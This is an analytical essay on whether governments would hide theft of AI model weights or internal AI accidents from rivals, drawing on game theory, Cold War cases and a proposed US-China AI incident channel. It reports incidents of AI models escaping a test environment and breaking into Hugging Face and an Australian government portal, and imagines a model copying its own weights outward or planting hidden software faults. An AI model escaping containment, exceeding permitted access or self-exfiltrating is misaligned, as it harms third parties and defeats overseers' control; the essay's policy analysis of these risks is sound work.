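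Jessica Weeks, another contributor to Goddard's roundtable, doubts that elected leaders would behave as Carson expects. They want to stay in office, and a leader who hides a rival's attack may look weak for doing nothing, or dishonest if the story leaks. Carson grants that leaders' motives are more complicated than his theory allows. But he thinks that few leaders could survive a regional or world war, and that they can reassure the hawks in a closed briefing to an intelligence committee. His reply is reasonable for war, but less persuasive when the danger is a round of sanctions, which a leader could easily survive.

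John Schuessler sees a central tension in the theory and asks why small wars are so hard to contain if everybody loses from a large one. He suspects that moderate stakes largely explain the restraint in these cases, because the powers could accept losing, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Carson answers that wars can grow by accident, through a series of retaliations that nobody planned. That explains why leaders want control, but it does not really answer Schuessler's point about stakes.

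Winter-Levy objects that such secrets are now getting harder to keep. Commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators have exposed operations that would once have stayed hidden. The research group Bellingcat apparently identified the Russian agents who went to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal, and British officials reportedly learned of some of its findings only shortly before the public did. Carson expects governments to adapt, perhaps by relying more on open secrets that they never acknowledge, but Winter-Levy would like to know how they would do so. Copying a model leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph, so this objection is probably weaker for stolen weights than for tanks, although security firms and talkative employees could expose either.

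### From pilots to weights

Carson limits his theory to local wars that might spread, so it does not strictly cover stolen weights. He told E-International Relations that other considerations often drive secrecy in peacetime operations, though he thinks similar reasoning could apply to trade disputes. His work with Allison Carnegie may be more relevant. They found that the US government kept quiet about some countries' secret nuclear programmes, including Israel's, because it feared that exposure would convince other governments that the rules were failing and that they needed weapons too. In the theft imagined earlier, where victim and thief are about to discuss limits on AI, the victim might worry that news of the theft would persuade other states that limits are pointless.

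The fear of public demands for retaliation applies fairly well to the theft of a model, even if those demands would be milder than in Korea. Thief and victim might both prefer to avoid an unplanned sequence of sanctions, expulsions and counter-hacking.

But this is collusion only if the thief knows that the victim has found out. Soviet pilots who fought Americans at close range, and who soon stopped speaking Korean on the radio, could assume that somebody had noticed they were Soviet. A thief of weights may have only a hint, such as the four days offline in the imagined theft. It can't assume that a silent victim is holding back, because a victim that had noticed nothing would also be silent. Outsiders are in a worse position. Poznansky and Perkoski note that a victim that doesn't know who attacked it looks the same from outside as one that is pretending not to know.

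The larger difference is that Soviet pilots could go home, while a stolen model stays with the thief. By 1953 Chinese and North Korean pilots had taken over much of the flying, and after the armistice there was no more fighting to hide. The thief of a model can keep adapting and learning from it while the victim says nothing. The loss may shrink if the developer is still improving its models quickly. But if the stolen model is good enough to change the balance between the two states, Schuessler's point about stakes applies, and the victim may prefer an open confrontation to a quiet defeat. Tacit collusion seems most likely when the model is valuable but not decisive.

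The victim's silence may also encourage more theft. Carson concedes that collusion creates a moral hazard, since a state that expects its rival to cover for it runs less risk by intervening. A thief that steals one model and hears nothing from the victim will probably try to steal its successor.

Different people would hold the proof, too. In Korea, it consisted of classified intercepts and the memories of airmen under military discipline, and even then a general talked to reporters. After a theft of weights, much of the proof would be in a private company's logs. The engineers who found the intrusion could resign and take jobs elsewhere, and the company may have hired an outside security firm that would like the credit.

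The thief could expose the theft itself by selling access to its copy or releasing a product built on it. Outsiders could then compare the answers with those of the developer's public models and might notice the same odd mistakes. Further training would hide some of the resemblance. The thief could also claim that it had merely distilled the developer's model. Distillation would be embarrassing but much less serious than theft, and the claim would be hard to disprove from the answers alone. The thief's safest course is to use the copy only inside its own laboratories and give up whatever it might have earned from it.

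### A hostile witness

A victim that keeps a theft secret depends on a hostile thief to keep it secret too. The thief knows what happened and can contradict any cover story. Eisenhower's officials learned this when they called the U-2 a weather plane while Khrushchev was holding its pilot. If the developer in the imagined theft blames its four days offline on a cooling fault, the thief will know this is probably untrue and can wait for a convenient moment to prove it.

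Someone on the thief's side may also reveal the theft for reasons that have nothing to do with the victim and that the victim can't control. The full story of Soviet involvement in the Korean War came out largely through the Soviets themselves. Soviet veterans began describing their part in the war in the Soviet press in 1989, when many of the American records were still classified. Similarly, a thief state could get a new leader who wants to discredit the old one, or an engineer from its laboratory could defect to a third country.

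A 1989 model by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons helps show how such a listener affects what the victim can say to others. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008), a thesis that extends the model, describes one speaker who knows something and two listeners who have to decide what to do. The speaker can address them together in public or separately in private. Talk is "cheap", meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by talking and the talk proves nothing, so the listeners should believe it only if the speaker would not gain by lying.

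In the simplest version, there are two possible situations, and only the speaker knows which is real. Let *a* be what the speaker gains with the first listener by telling the truth instead of lying, and *b* the same for the second listener. Either can be negative. The first listener can believe the speaker in private if *a* is at least zero in both situations. In public, *a* + *b* must be at least zero in both. Adding a second listener can therefore make an otherwise unreliable speaker honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call discipline, or make a speaker who would have been honest in private unreliable, which they call subversion.

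Neither listener in their model knows the truth beforehand, but the thief does, so the model needs some adapting. Here *b* is the harm the thief can do to a developer that it hears lying. Suppose an ally asks whether the developer's weights have been stolen. If they have, telling the truth leaves the developer 3 worse off than a successful lie would, so *a* is −3. If they haven't, the truth leaves it 3 better off, so *a* is 3. (These numbers are invented.) In private the developer would say no in either case, so the ally learns nothing from the answer. In public, the thief could expose a false denial and leave the developer 5 worse off, so *b* is 5. Admitting a real theft is then better than denying it by −3 + 5 = 2, so the developer would not deny one, and the ally can believe a public denial.

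This works only if the thief is likely to contradict a false denial. If the chance of that is below 60 per cent (3 divided by 5), the victim is again better off lying. Public denials are therefore nearly worthless as evidence when thief and victim tacitly collude. An ally that suspects the rival has its own reasons for silence should not take that silence as reassurance.

When the thief is listening, the victim has more reason to be honest about the theft but less reason to be open about things the thief doesn't know, such as the progress of the investigation. Suppose the ally asks whether the victim has worked out who did it, and an honest answer is worth 2 with the ally, in private or in public. The victim would tell the truth in private, but a public yes would prompt the thief to search its own laboratory for the victim's source. If that harm counts for 5, the total falls to −3.

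McLean allowed for three possible situations instead of two and found cases in which a speaker can be honest with each listener in private but not with both in public. Similarly, a victim might be able to speak frankly to its ally and to the thief in separate private talks, but be unable to make a believable public statement.

### Threatening to tell

A thief that can expose the victim may threaten to do so unless it gets something in return, such as a concession in the talks on AI. Bargaining theory covers how much such a threat is worth, but the thief can make it only if a few conditions hold.

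The thief needs proof that it has the model. It can easily convince the developer by sending a few thousand of the model's weights, which nobody could have guessed. Convincing the public is harder if the developer never released the model, because outsiders have nothing to compare the weights with. Publishing the whole model would show that a powerful model had leaked, but it would also give the model to all the thief's other competitors.

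The thief must also have little to lose from confessing. A government already under heavy sanctions might not mind a few more, but one hoping for a trade agreement would. The thief may not have to confess, though. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that blackmailers who use stolen material can stay anonymous, since the material itself proves they have it. In 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace leaked Sony's emails and demanded that the company drop *The Interview*, a comedy about North Korea's leader. North Korea denied involvement, and the threat still partly worked. Anonymity would be harder to keep with a stolen frontier model, since there are so few suspects.

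For the threat to work, exposure also has to hurt the victim, which depends largely on what the victim has already done. If it has told its allies and briefed its legislature, the thief has little left to reveal. If the victim has denied the theft, the thief can reveal both the theft and the fact that the victim lied about it. Even then, the victim might refuse the thief's demands, because the thief would still know the secret and could make the same threat again. Giving in is easier when the threat is made in private, since outsiders won't see it.

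The victim can also threaten to expose the theft unless the thief meets a demand, for instance to stop using the copy for weapons research. This requires evidence that the victim can show without losing its source, and a thief that cares about its reputation. The Soviet Union would have cared in 1951, because it was posing as a neutral in Korea. If the victim carries out the threat, it has to be ready for questions about its security and demands that it act. If it names the thief and then does nothing, it has the problem that Shulsky describes.

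When exposure would hurt both sides badly, neither can very believably threaten to reveal the theft, and the secret may last for years. But the balance can shift, and delay mostly hurts the victim. In the first weeks, the victim can say it caught a thief and is deciding what to do. After a year, it would also have to explain why it had stayed silent.

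## How hiding an internal accident differs

An internal accident is a dangerous failure of a state's own AI system or laboratory that no rival caused, such as an agent that breaks out of a test and damages other people's computers. A state may be able to keep its rival from learning of such an accident, but it can't do this with a theft, because the rival that stole the model knew about it first.

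### Theft and accident compared

| | Theft of weights by a rival state | Internal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows at the start | The thief, and the developer once it notices | Usually the developer, but sometimes the people harmed notice first |
| Is the rival an audience for the silence? | Not for the loss, only for the discovery and the victim's plans | Yes, for the whole event |
| What disclosure tells the rival | That the victim has noticed, and perhaps how | That the accident happened, what the system can do and how badly its developer controls it |
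| Who is in danger | Anyone the thief uses the copy against, and the thief if the model is unsafe | Anyone the system can reach, possibly including the rival's citizens |
| Does a warning help the rival protect itself? | Not against the theft, but perhaps against a flaw in the model | Often |
| Who can expose the secret | The thief, the victim's staff and anyone they have told | The developer's staff, the people harmed, and a rival that finds out |

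Announcing an accident usually reveals more to a rival than announcing a theft. A rival that has stolen the model can measure its abilities directly, while one that hears of an accident may learn for the first time that the other state has a system powerful enough to cause it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think safety talks with China offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this too, so they have reason to report accidents sparingly.

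A rival also has more reason to complain that nobody warned it about an accident than that nobody told it about a theft it committed, because it already knew about the theft. With a warning about the accident, it could have disconnected some of its networks or checked whether its own models had the same fault.

### Two accidents in 2026

In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into its data-processing systems. It suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not say whose. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, had broken in. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the models escaped from a closed-off environment where OpenAI was testing what they could do, reached the open internet and picked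 Hugging Face as a likely source of models and data that would help them complete the test.

In CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says the company had already suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. Only a few developers could have built it. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have had to hope that Hugging Face, a technically skilled company with records of the attack, would not trace it to OpenAI. But by admitting its role, OpenAI also revealed to its competitors and every foreign intelligence service that it had an unreleased model able to take part in such a break-in.

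The other accident took longer to come out. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the accident until September. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

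Both were company incidents, and neither Hugging Face nor Australia is a rival of the United States. There is no public evidence that the American government helped conceal either one. They are weak evidence of how a government would decide whether to tell a rival, since OpenAI had customers and regulators to consider and a military laboratory has fewer of both. They do show that an AI accident can end up on a stranger's computers, where the developer no longer controls the evidence, and that the delay can vary widely. Because both accidents got out of the laboratory, they are a poor guide to accidents that stay inside, where concealment is easiest.

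### What a rival can infer from silence

Even if nobody leaks and nothing escapes, a rival can ask why a state has not shown that all is well. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of inference in 1981, mainly for sellers who know the quality of their goods. In their models, a seller can keep quiet but can't fake proof. Sellers with the best goods prove their quality, so buyers assume that the silent ones are worse than average. The best of the remaining sellers then gain by proving theirs too, and this continues until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

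To apply this to AI accidents, suppose every developer reviews the harm its systems did in the past year and tells its government the result. In this invented example, the result is equally likely to be 0, 10, 40 or 100 on some scale, and each government wants its rival to think the harm was small. If every government kept quiet, the rival would guess the average, 37.5, so a government with a 0 or a 10 would do better by publishing. The remaining results, 40 and 100, average 70, so a government with a 40 would publish too. The rival would then infer that any government that kept quiet had a 100.

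Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, replied in 1985 that investors often can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. The same is true of governments. A developer may not have finished its review, or may not have told anyone in government about it. Suppose this happens half the time, and that a government without a result can't prove that it has none. There are then eight equally likely cases:

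- In four of them the government has no result, and the average harm is 37.5.
- In the other four it has a result of 0, 10, 40 or 100.

Governments that find a harm of 0, 10 or 40 still publish. The silent cases are the four without a result and the one with a harm of 100, so the rival's estimate after silence is (4 × 37.5 + 100) ÷ 5 = 50. Silence therefore helps the government with the worst accident, because its rival believes the harm was half what it was. A government that really has no result is worse off, because the rival estimates its harm at 50 instead of 37.5.

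Often the rival mainly wants to know whether there was an accident at all, and it is hard to prove that there wasn't. If 100 of 1,000 laboratories have a serious accident in a given year and none ever reports one, the rival learns nothing from silence, and its estimate for any one laboratory stays at 10%. But suppose 80 of the 100 laboratories with accidents go offline for four days, as in the theft imagined earlier, and so do 90 of the 900 without. If the rival sees a laboratory go offline for that long, the chance that the laboratory had an accident is 80 ÷ (80 + 90), or about 47%.

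Inspections would make silence even more suspicious. If inspectors certified nine in ten of the 90 accident-free laboratories on request, only 9 would lack a certificate. The chance that a laboratory that went offline and has no certificate had an accident would then be 80 ÷ (80 + 9), or about 90%. A state that expects to hide accidents therefore has a reason to oppose inspections, even ones it could refuse.

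The inference is weaker in practice, because states have reasons to hide good news too. To prove that its laboratory is safe, a state might have to show logs that reveal how its models work. Robert Verrecchia, another accounting theorist, showed in 1983 that when people have something to lose by disclosing information, their silence doesn't have to mean that the news is as bad as possible.

A thief could use the same method to estimate whether the victim has noticed the theft. An uninvolved rival that saw the same four days offline might conclude there had been an accident.

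### Kyshtym

Sometimes a rival learns of an accident and says nothing. The best-known example is the explosion on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. The cooling failed in an underground tank of liquid nuclear waste, and the waste dried out, heated up and blew off the lid. The fallout contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. Over the next two years the authorities moved out more than 10,000 people, mostly without explaining why. A local newspaper attributed the strange colours in the sky to the northern lights.

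The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. Most Western readers first heard of it in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned it in the magazine *New Scientist* as if it were common knowledge. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then built his case from Soviet scientific papers on how plants, fish and animals took up radioactive strontium. The papers did not give the source of the contamination, but the contaminated area was far too large for an experiment. Scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, reached a similar conclusion from the same papers and noticed that about 30 small communities had vanished from later Soviet maps. Neither analysis depended on a leak, but both came about two decades after the accident.

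The CIA already had reports of an accident near Kyshtym by 1959, according to papers it released in 1977 after a Freedom of Information Act request from the campaigner Ralph Nader's organisation. The reports were mostly second-hand and gave different dates and causes, so the agency probably knew that something serious had happened but not exactly what.

The CIA's motive for keeping quiet is much less certain. *No Nukes* (1979), a handbook by Anna Gyorgy and others for opponents of nuclear power, says that the CIA wanted to protect the young American nuclear industry from bad publicity. Nader suspected the same. This is plausible, because Washington was promoting civilian nuclear power at the time, but it is an inference by critics of the industry, and the heavily censored papers do not appear to state a motive. The CIA also had informants to protect, and it was sending spy planes over the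 region. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down in May 1960 was crossing the same part of the Urals. The CIA may also have had no special motive, since intelligence agencies keep most of their reports secret.

Kyshtym therefore supports only the claim that a rival's silence does not prove its ignorance. It isn't good evidence that Washington and Moscow colluded. In Korea, each side could see the other holding back, but there is no sign that Moscow knew what the CIA had heard about Kyshtym.

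The Soviet Union's silence also deprived the United States of a useful warning. The United States stored liquid waste from its own plutonium production in tanks at Hanford, in Washington state, and its engineers would have wanted to know why the Soviet tank exploded. The CIA's reports were too vague to explain it. A state that hides an AI accident may likewise leave its rival with only a rumour when the rival needs to know the cause.

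### The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi approved a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI accidents. Earlier that week, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

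*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what the notices would contain.

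Bessent has since told Axios that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats, as Courtenay Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. In remarks released on 11 November, he spoke of prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's models, but gave no start date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. On 17 November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be, or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears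 to have announced that the channel is working or published any rules for it.

The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. They exchange short, formatted notices about arms control over a secure link, day and night. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees a problem with copying them. A government knows the facts about its own missiles, but private companies develop the most advanced AI, and the government can't pass on what they haven't told it. Some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. If a company took as long to report as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, an alert to Beijing or Washington would arrive far too late.

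*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes how an AI that disrupted the controls of nuclear forces, or began a military cyberattack, could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. A message admitting an accident could then prevent a war, but only if the recipient believes it, and a state that had attacked would also want to call it an accident. This is a good reason to agree beforehand on what evidence a notice should include. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

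Neither government has mentioned stolen weights in anything it has published about the channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation, not among the subjects of the proposed alerts. An incident "involving" a country's models could, read literally, include the theft of one, but the channel is meant for telling the other government something it doesn't know, and a thief already knows about its own theft. A victim would be more likely to use the channel to protest. Confidential terms may contain more on this.

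### Warning the thief about its copy

A notice to the thief could still be useful if it were about the model rather than the theft. Suppose that some months after the theft, the developer finds that long further training makes its model plant hidden faults in the software it writes. The thief may be training its copy the same way and using it to write software for power stations. The victim's government could tell the thief which training causes this behavior and how to test for it.

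The thief has good reason to distrust a warning that the model is unsafe. The victim wants the thief to stop using the copy whether or not the model is dangerous, and during the Cold War the United States reportedly supplied Soviet buyers with sabotaged technology. A warning without evidence therefore does little to convince the thief. A test that the thief can run on its own machines is much more convincing, but it also helps the thief repair the copy. Any warning also confirms that the victim has discovered the theft, unless the thief already knew.

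Whether the victim should warn the thief about a fault depends mostly on who would get hurt. If the fault only makes the copy worse at chemistry, the victim has no reason to mention it. If the copy might cause a disaster that spreads beyond the thief's laboratories, a warning is probably better, even though it would help the thief improve the model. If models the victim has already released share the fault, the victim might avoid the choice by publishing the fault as ordinary safety research. The thief would then read about it without anyone having to mention a theft.

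A 2026 case suggests that a government will investigate a danger even if an unfriendly source reports it. On 10 September Anthropic published a report alleging that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had been routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. China's internet regulator is investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator evidently cared more about Chinese data than about who had raised the alarm, though the parallel is loose because the allegation was public and did not concern stolen weights.

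### Mixed cases

A victim might pass a theft off as an accident, for example by saying it took its computers offline because an agent had misbehaved in a test. This explains the four days better than a cooling fault would, and the thief can't easily disprove it, since a laboratory can suffer a theft and an accident in the same week. But other governments would ask whether the agent had reached their networks, and the state would look careless with dangerous systems. An uninvolved rival may also demand details through the incident channel, which the victim would have to invent.

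The opposite lie is to blame an accident on a rival. A government whose own AI system has shut down a port may prefer to say foreign hackers did it. The accused state knows it did not, provided its leaders can trust what their own agencies tell them. If it can see that the port has closed, it may work out that the accuser has had an accident. The lie therefore tends to reveal the secret to the rival while hiding it from everyone else. It is also dangerous, because the public may demand retaliation for an attack that never happened. A government that sincerely mistakes its own accident for an attack creates the same danger, and the rival's denial would be true but hard to believe.

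A model that copies its own weights to outside computers combines the two kinds of secret, because the developer has lost control of a copy although nobody has stolen it. The models in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet, but as far as is publicly known they did not copy themselves anywhere. If a model did, its developer might not know where the copy was. It could be running on rented computers in the rival state without the government there knowing. If the developer stayed silent, that government might not learn of the loss, but it would also be unable to look for the copy. If its security service found the copy by chance, it might take it for a foreign attack, or keep it. The rival would then know it had the weights, while the developer might still believe that nobody had them.

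When a stolen model fails while the thief is using it, the thief has an accident to hide. The victim may not know about the accident, and the thief can't ask the developer for help without admitting the theft. It is also unclear whether an agreement on incidents involving "each country's models" would treat the stolen model as the thief's or the victim's. If the failure stays inside the thief's laboratory, the thief can probably conceal both the accident and the theft.

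If the copy breaks into computers in another country, investigators there may recognise the victim's model from the way it works, much as Hugging Face guessed that its intruder came from a frontier laboratory. They would then suspect the victim, which could clear itself only by revealing a theft it had hidden for months, and by then the disclosure would look like an excuse. If the victim had told allies about the theft before the attack, they could at least confirm that it had done so.

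## Bargaining leverage after a theft and after a hidden accident

In the theft imagined earlier, the victim and the thief are about to open talks on limits to AI. A state has leverage in such talks when it can get a better settlement because refusal would hurt the other side more, or because the other side believes it would. The victim's silence adds to its leverage only if that silence changes what the thief would accept. An accident might weaken the same state just as much, but the rival may not know about it. A bargaining model that political scientists use to explain wars helps put rough numbers on the difference.

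### Fearon's model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when they should be able to reach a settlement beforehand that spares both of them the losses of fighting. He imagines two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, in the same units as the prize.

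On average, A gets p − *a* from a contest and B gets 1 − p − *b*. A prefers any share above p − *a* to fighting. B prefers letting A have any share below p + *b* to fighting, because B then keeps more than 1 − p − *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − *a* and p + *b*, the bargaining range, to a contest. This range always exists if a contest is costly, the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

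For the AI talks, suppose the prize is a fixed allowance of computing power for training new AI models. If the talks fail, the contest is more likely to be an expensive race, with sanctions and hacking on both sides, than a war. Let A be the state that will suffer the theft or the accident, and let a contest cost each side 0.10. Before anything goes wrong, p is 0.70, so the bargaining range runs from 0.60 to 0.80. If A makes a final demand that B can only accept or refuse, A will demand 0.80, the most B would accept.

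If bargaining were always this easy, states would never fight. One of Fearon's explanations for why they do is private information, meaning something relevant that only one side knows. B may be stronger than it looks, or may mind a contest less than A thinks. A then has to guess how much B will accept. A larger demand gets A more if B agrees, but B is more likely to refuse it. Unless A is very afraid of a contest, its best demand usually carries some risk of one.

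Asking B doesn't solve this, because B will give whatever answer gets it the best terms, true or not. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders were not much impressed, as their secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

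More skilled negotiators may not avoid this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which discusses how AI systems might bargain with one another, points out that such failures come from the parties' incentives, not from a lack of ability.

### The same loss, stolen or hidden

Suppose the theft lowers p from 0.70 to 0.55 because B can now use A's best AI model. The bargaining range falls to between 0.45 and 0.65, so A can get at most 0.65. If both sides know how much the theft lowered p, A gets the same 0.65 whether it announces the theft or denies it. If A still demanded 0.80, B would refuse, because it would keep only 0.20 by accepting and can expect 0.35 from a contest.

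Now suppose nobody has stolen the model, but an accident in A's laboratory has forced the developer to withdraw it. This also lowers p to 0.55. B has heard nothing definite and puts the probability of an accident at 0.2. Its estimate of p is therefore 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.67, and it will accept any demand up to 0.77. By hiding the accident, A gets 0.12 more than the 0.65 it would get by admitting it.

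| Case | Actual p | B's estimate of p | The most A can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened, and B knows this | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B has stolen the weights, and both sides know the effect | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A has had an accident and admits it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A has had an accident and hides it | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| A has had no accident, but B suspects one | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

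A's gain from concealment is the size of its loss, 0.15, multiplied by the probability B assigns to the loss not having happened. For the accident, this is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. For the theft, it is zero, because B has the weights and so knows about the loss. If B were already 80% sure of an accident, A would gain only 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 by hiding it.

If A has had no accident, B's suspicion reduces A's share from 0.80 to 0.77, so A would give up as much as 0.03 to prove that its laboratory is sound. If A could prove this by giving up little, its silence would reveal an accident through the unraveling described earlier, and it would gain nothing by hiding one. The 0.2 must be B's estimate after taking A's silence into account.

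A also keeps the 0.12 only until B finds out about the accident. If B learns of it after signing, B may insist on new terms, since no court can hold it to the agreement. A does worse if B learns of the accident before the talks and says nothing, as the CIA did about the explosion near Kyshtym. A would then demand 0.77 and B would refuse, leaving A with 0.45 from the contest instead of the 0.65 it could have got. A should demand 0.77 only if it thinks the chance that B secretly knows is below 37.5%, the point at which the expected result (0.625 × 0.77 + 0.375 × 0.45) equals 0.65.

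### Hiding the discovery at the negotiating table

The equal result after a theft depends on both sides knowing about it. If A has not noticed the theft, it still thinks p is 0.70 and demands 0.80. B refuses, and A ends up in a contest it had no reason to expect. In longer talks, B's sudden confidence might lead A to lower its demand or look for intruders.

A may also have discovered the theft and want to keep the discovery secret, for example to protect its source in the thief's laboratory. This is difficult to combine with hard bargaining. If A lowers its demand from 0.80 to 0.65, the thief can guess why. If A still demands 0.80 to hide what it knows, the talks fail and A gets 0.45 instead of 0.65. A might do better to delay the talks on another pretext, or to offer a concession on a different subject that would look normal. A's negotiators can also reveal the discovery by accident if their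 government tells them about it, and will make the wrong demand if it doesn't.

### Sanctions, anger and public threats

Disclosing the theft may change the bargain even though the thief learns nothing new about the loss. A's allies might promise to join in sanctions if the talks fail, in which case B would lose more from a contest. If this raises *b* from 0.10 to 0.18, B will accept demands of up to 0.73, and A will be 0.08 better off than if it had kept quiet.

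The sanctions add to A's leverage only if B can avoid them by settling. If the allies impose them whatever B does, they give B no extra reason to agree. Governments often find it hard to lift sanctions on a state that still has what it stole, so B may doubt that it would get any relief. A might obtain the same promise by telling its allies in confidence and letting them warn B privately, which would also avoid a public dispute.

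*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses to the theft of model weights, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The government would have a detailed, largely classified policy and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement. The main purpose is to deter theft. But the commitment would also make it harder for the government to stay silent after one, because a thief that knows the victim has noticed and sees no response will take the next warning less seriously.

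Disclosure can also make A's public angry. Suppose A's leader would suffer political damage worth 0.15 for signing any agreement with the thief, but none for refusing. A contest is still worth 0.45 to A, so the leader will accept nothing below 0.60, and the bargaining range shrinks to 0.60–0.65. If the damage were 0.25, the leader would need at least 0.70, which B would never accept, and the talks would fail even though both states would be better off with a deal.

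A little anger can help A if B makes the final offer. Before the disclosure, B could have offered just over 0.45, but now it must offer 0.60. If A makes the final demand, anger doesn't help, because A would get the full 0.65 anyway. B's leaders may also find it harder to give way after a public accusation, because any concession could look like an admission of guilt.

A leader can raise this kind of barrier on purpose. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon modelled a crisis in which a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers political damage at home. This damage, called audience costs, grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who publicly rejects any share below 0.60, and would lose 0.15 at home by accepting one, has good reason to keep that promise. B can see this, so the threat is more believable than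 the same words spoken in private. The leader still can't push B above 0.65, because audience costs don't make a contest worse for B.

Audience costs probably have little effect in practice. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would commit them to a course of action, and left themselves room to decide when and how to act. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that favoured a softer policy punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also doubted that authoritarian governments understood how backing down could hurt a democratic leader politically.

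A newer experiment gives the theory some support on this last point. For *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), Takei, Moon and Imada asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to imagine a dispute over an American military base abroad. Some read that a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force but then did nothing, and others that the leader made no threat. Those who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the leader's own people approved. The threat also made respondents more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points if the leader led a democracy and 23.7 if he led a dictatorship, a difference too small to be meaningful.

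So people facing a threat can recognise that an empty one would harm the government that makes it, and either kind of government may be able to benefit from this. But the respondents were ordinary citizens reading a short story, and leaders may judge real threats differently. Takei and colleagues mention historical evidence that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics when President Kennedy issued a televised ultimatum over the missiles in Cuba.

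The political backlash at home may also be too small to bind a leader when so much is at stake. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals by publicly promising not to use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a leader who could gain an enormous advantage by breaking the promise might willingly accept the usual backlash. The same should hold for backing down from a threat. A backlash equal to 0.15 of the value of a trade dispute may be almost nothing compared with the value of controlling the most powerful AI.

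### The price of the thief's silence

A thief that can prove the theft and has little to lose by admitting it may threaten to expose a victim that has kept quiet. The victim should never concede more for the thief's silence than it would lose from exposure. Suppose the victim, A, can get 0.65 in the talks. If exposure would anger the allies it deceived and lose it 0.05 in all, A might accept 0.60 in return for silence, but nothing lower.

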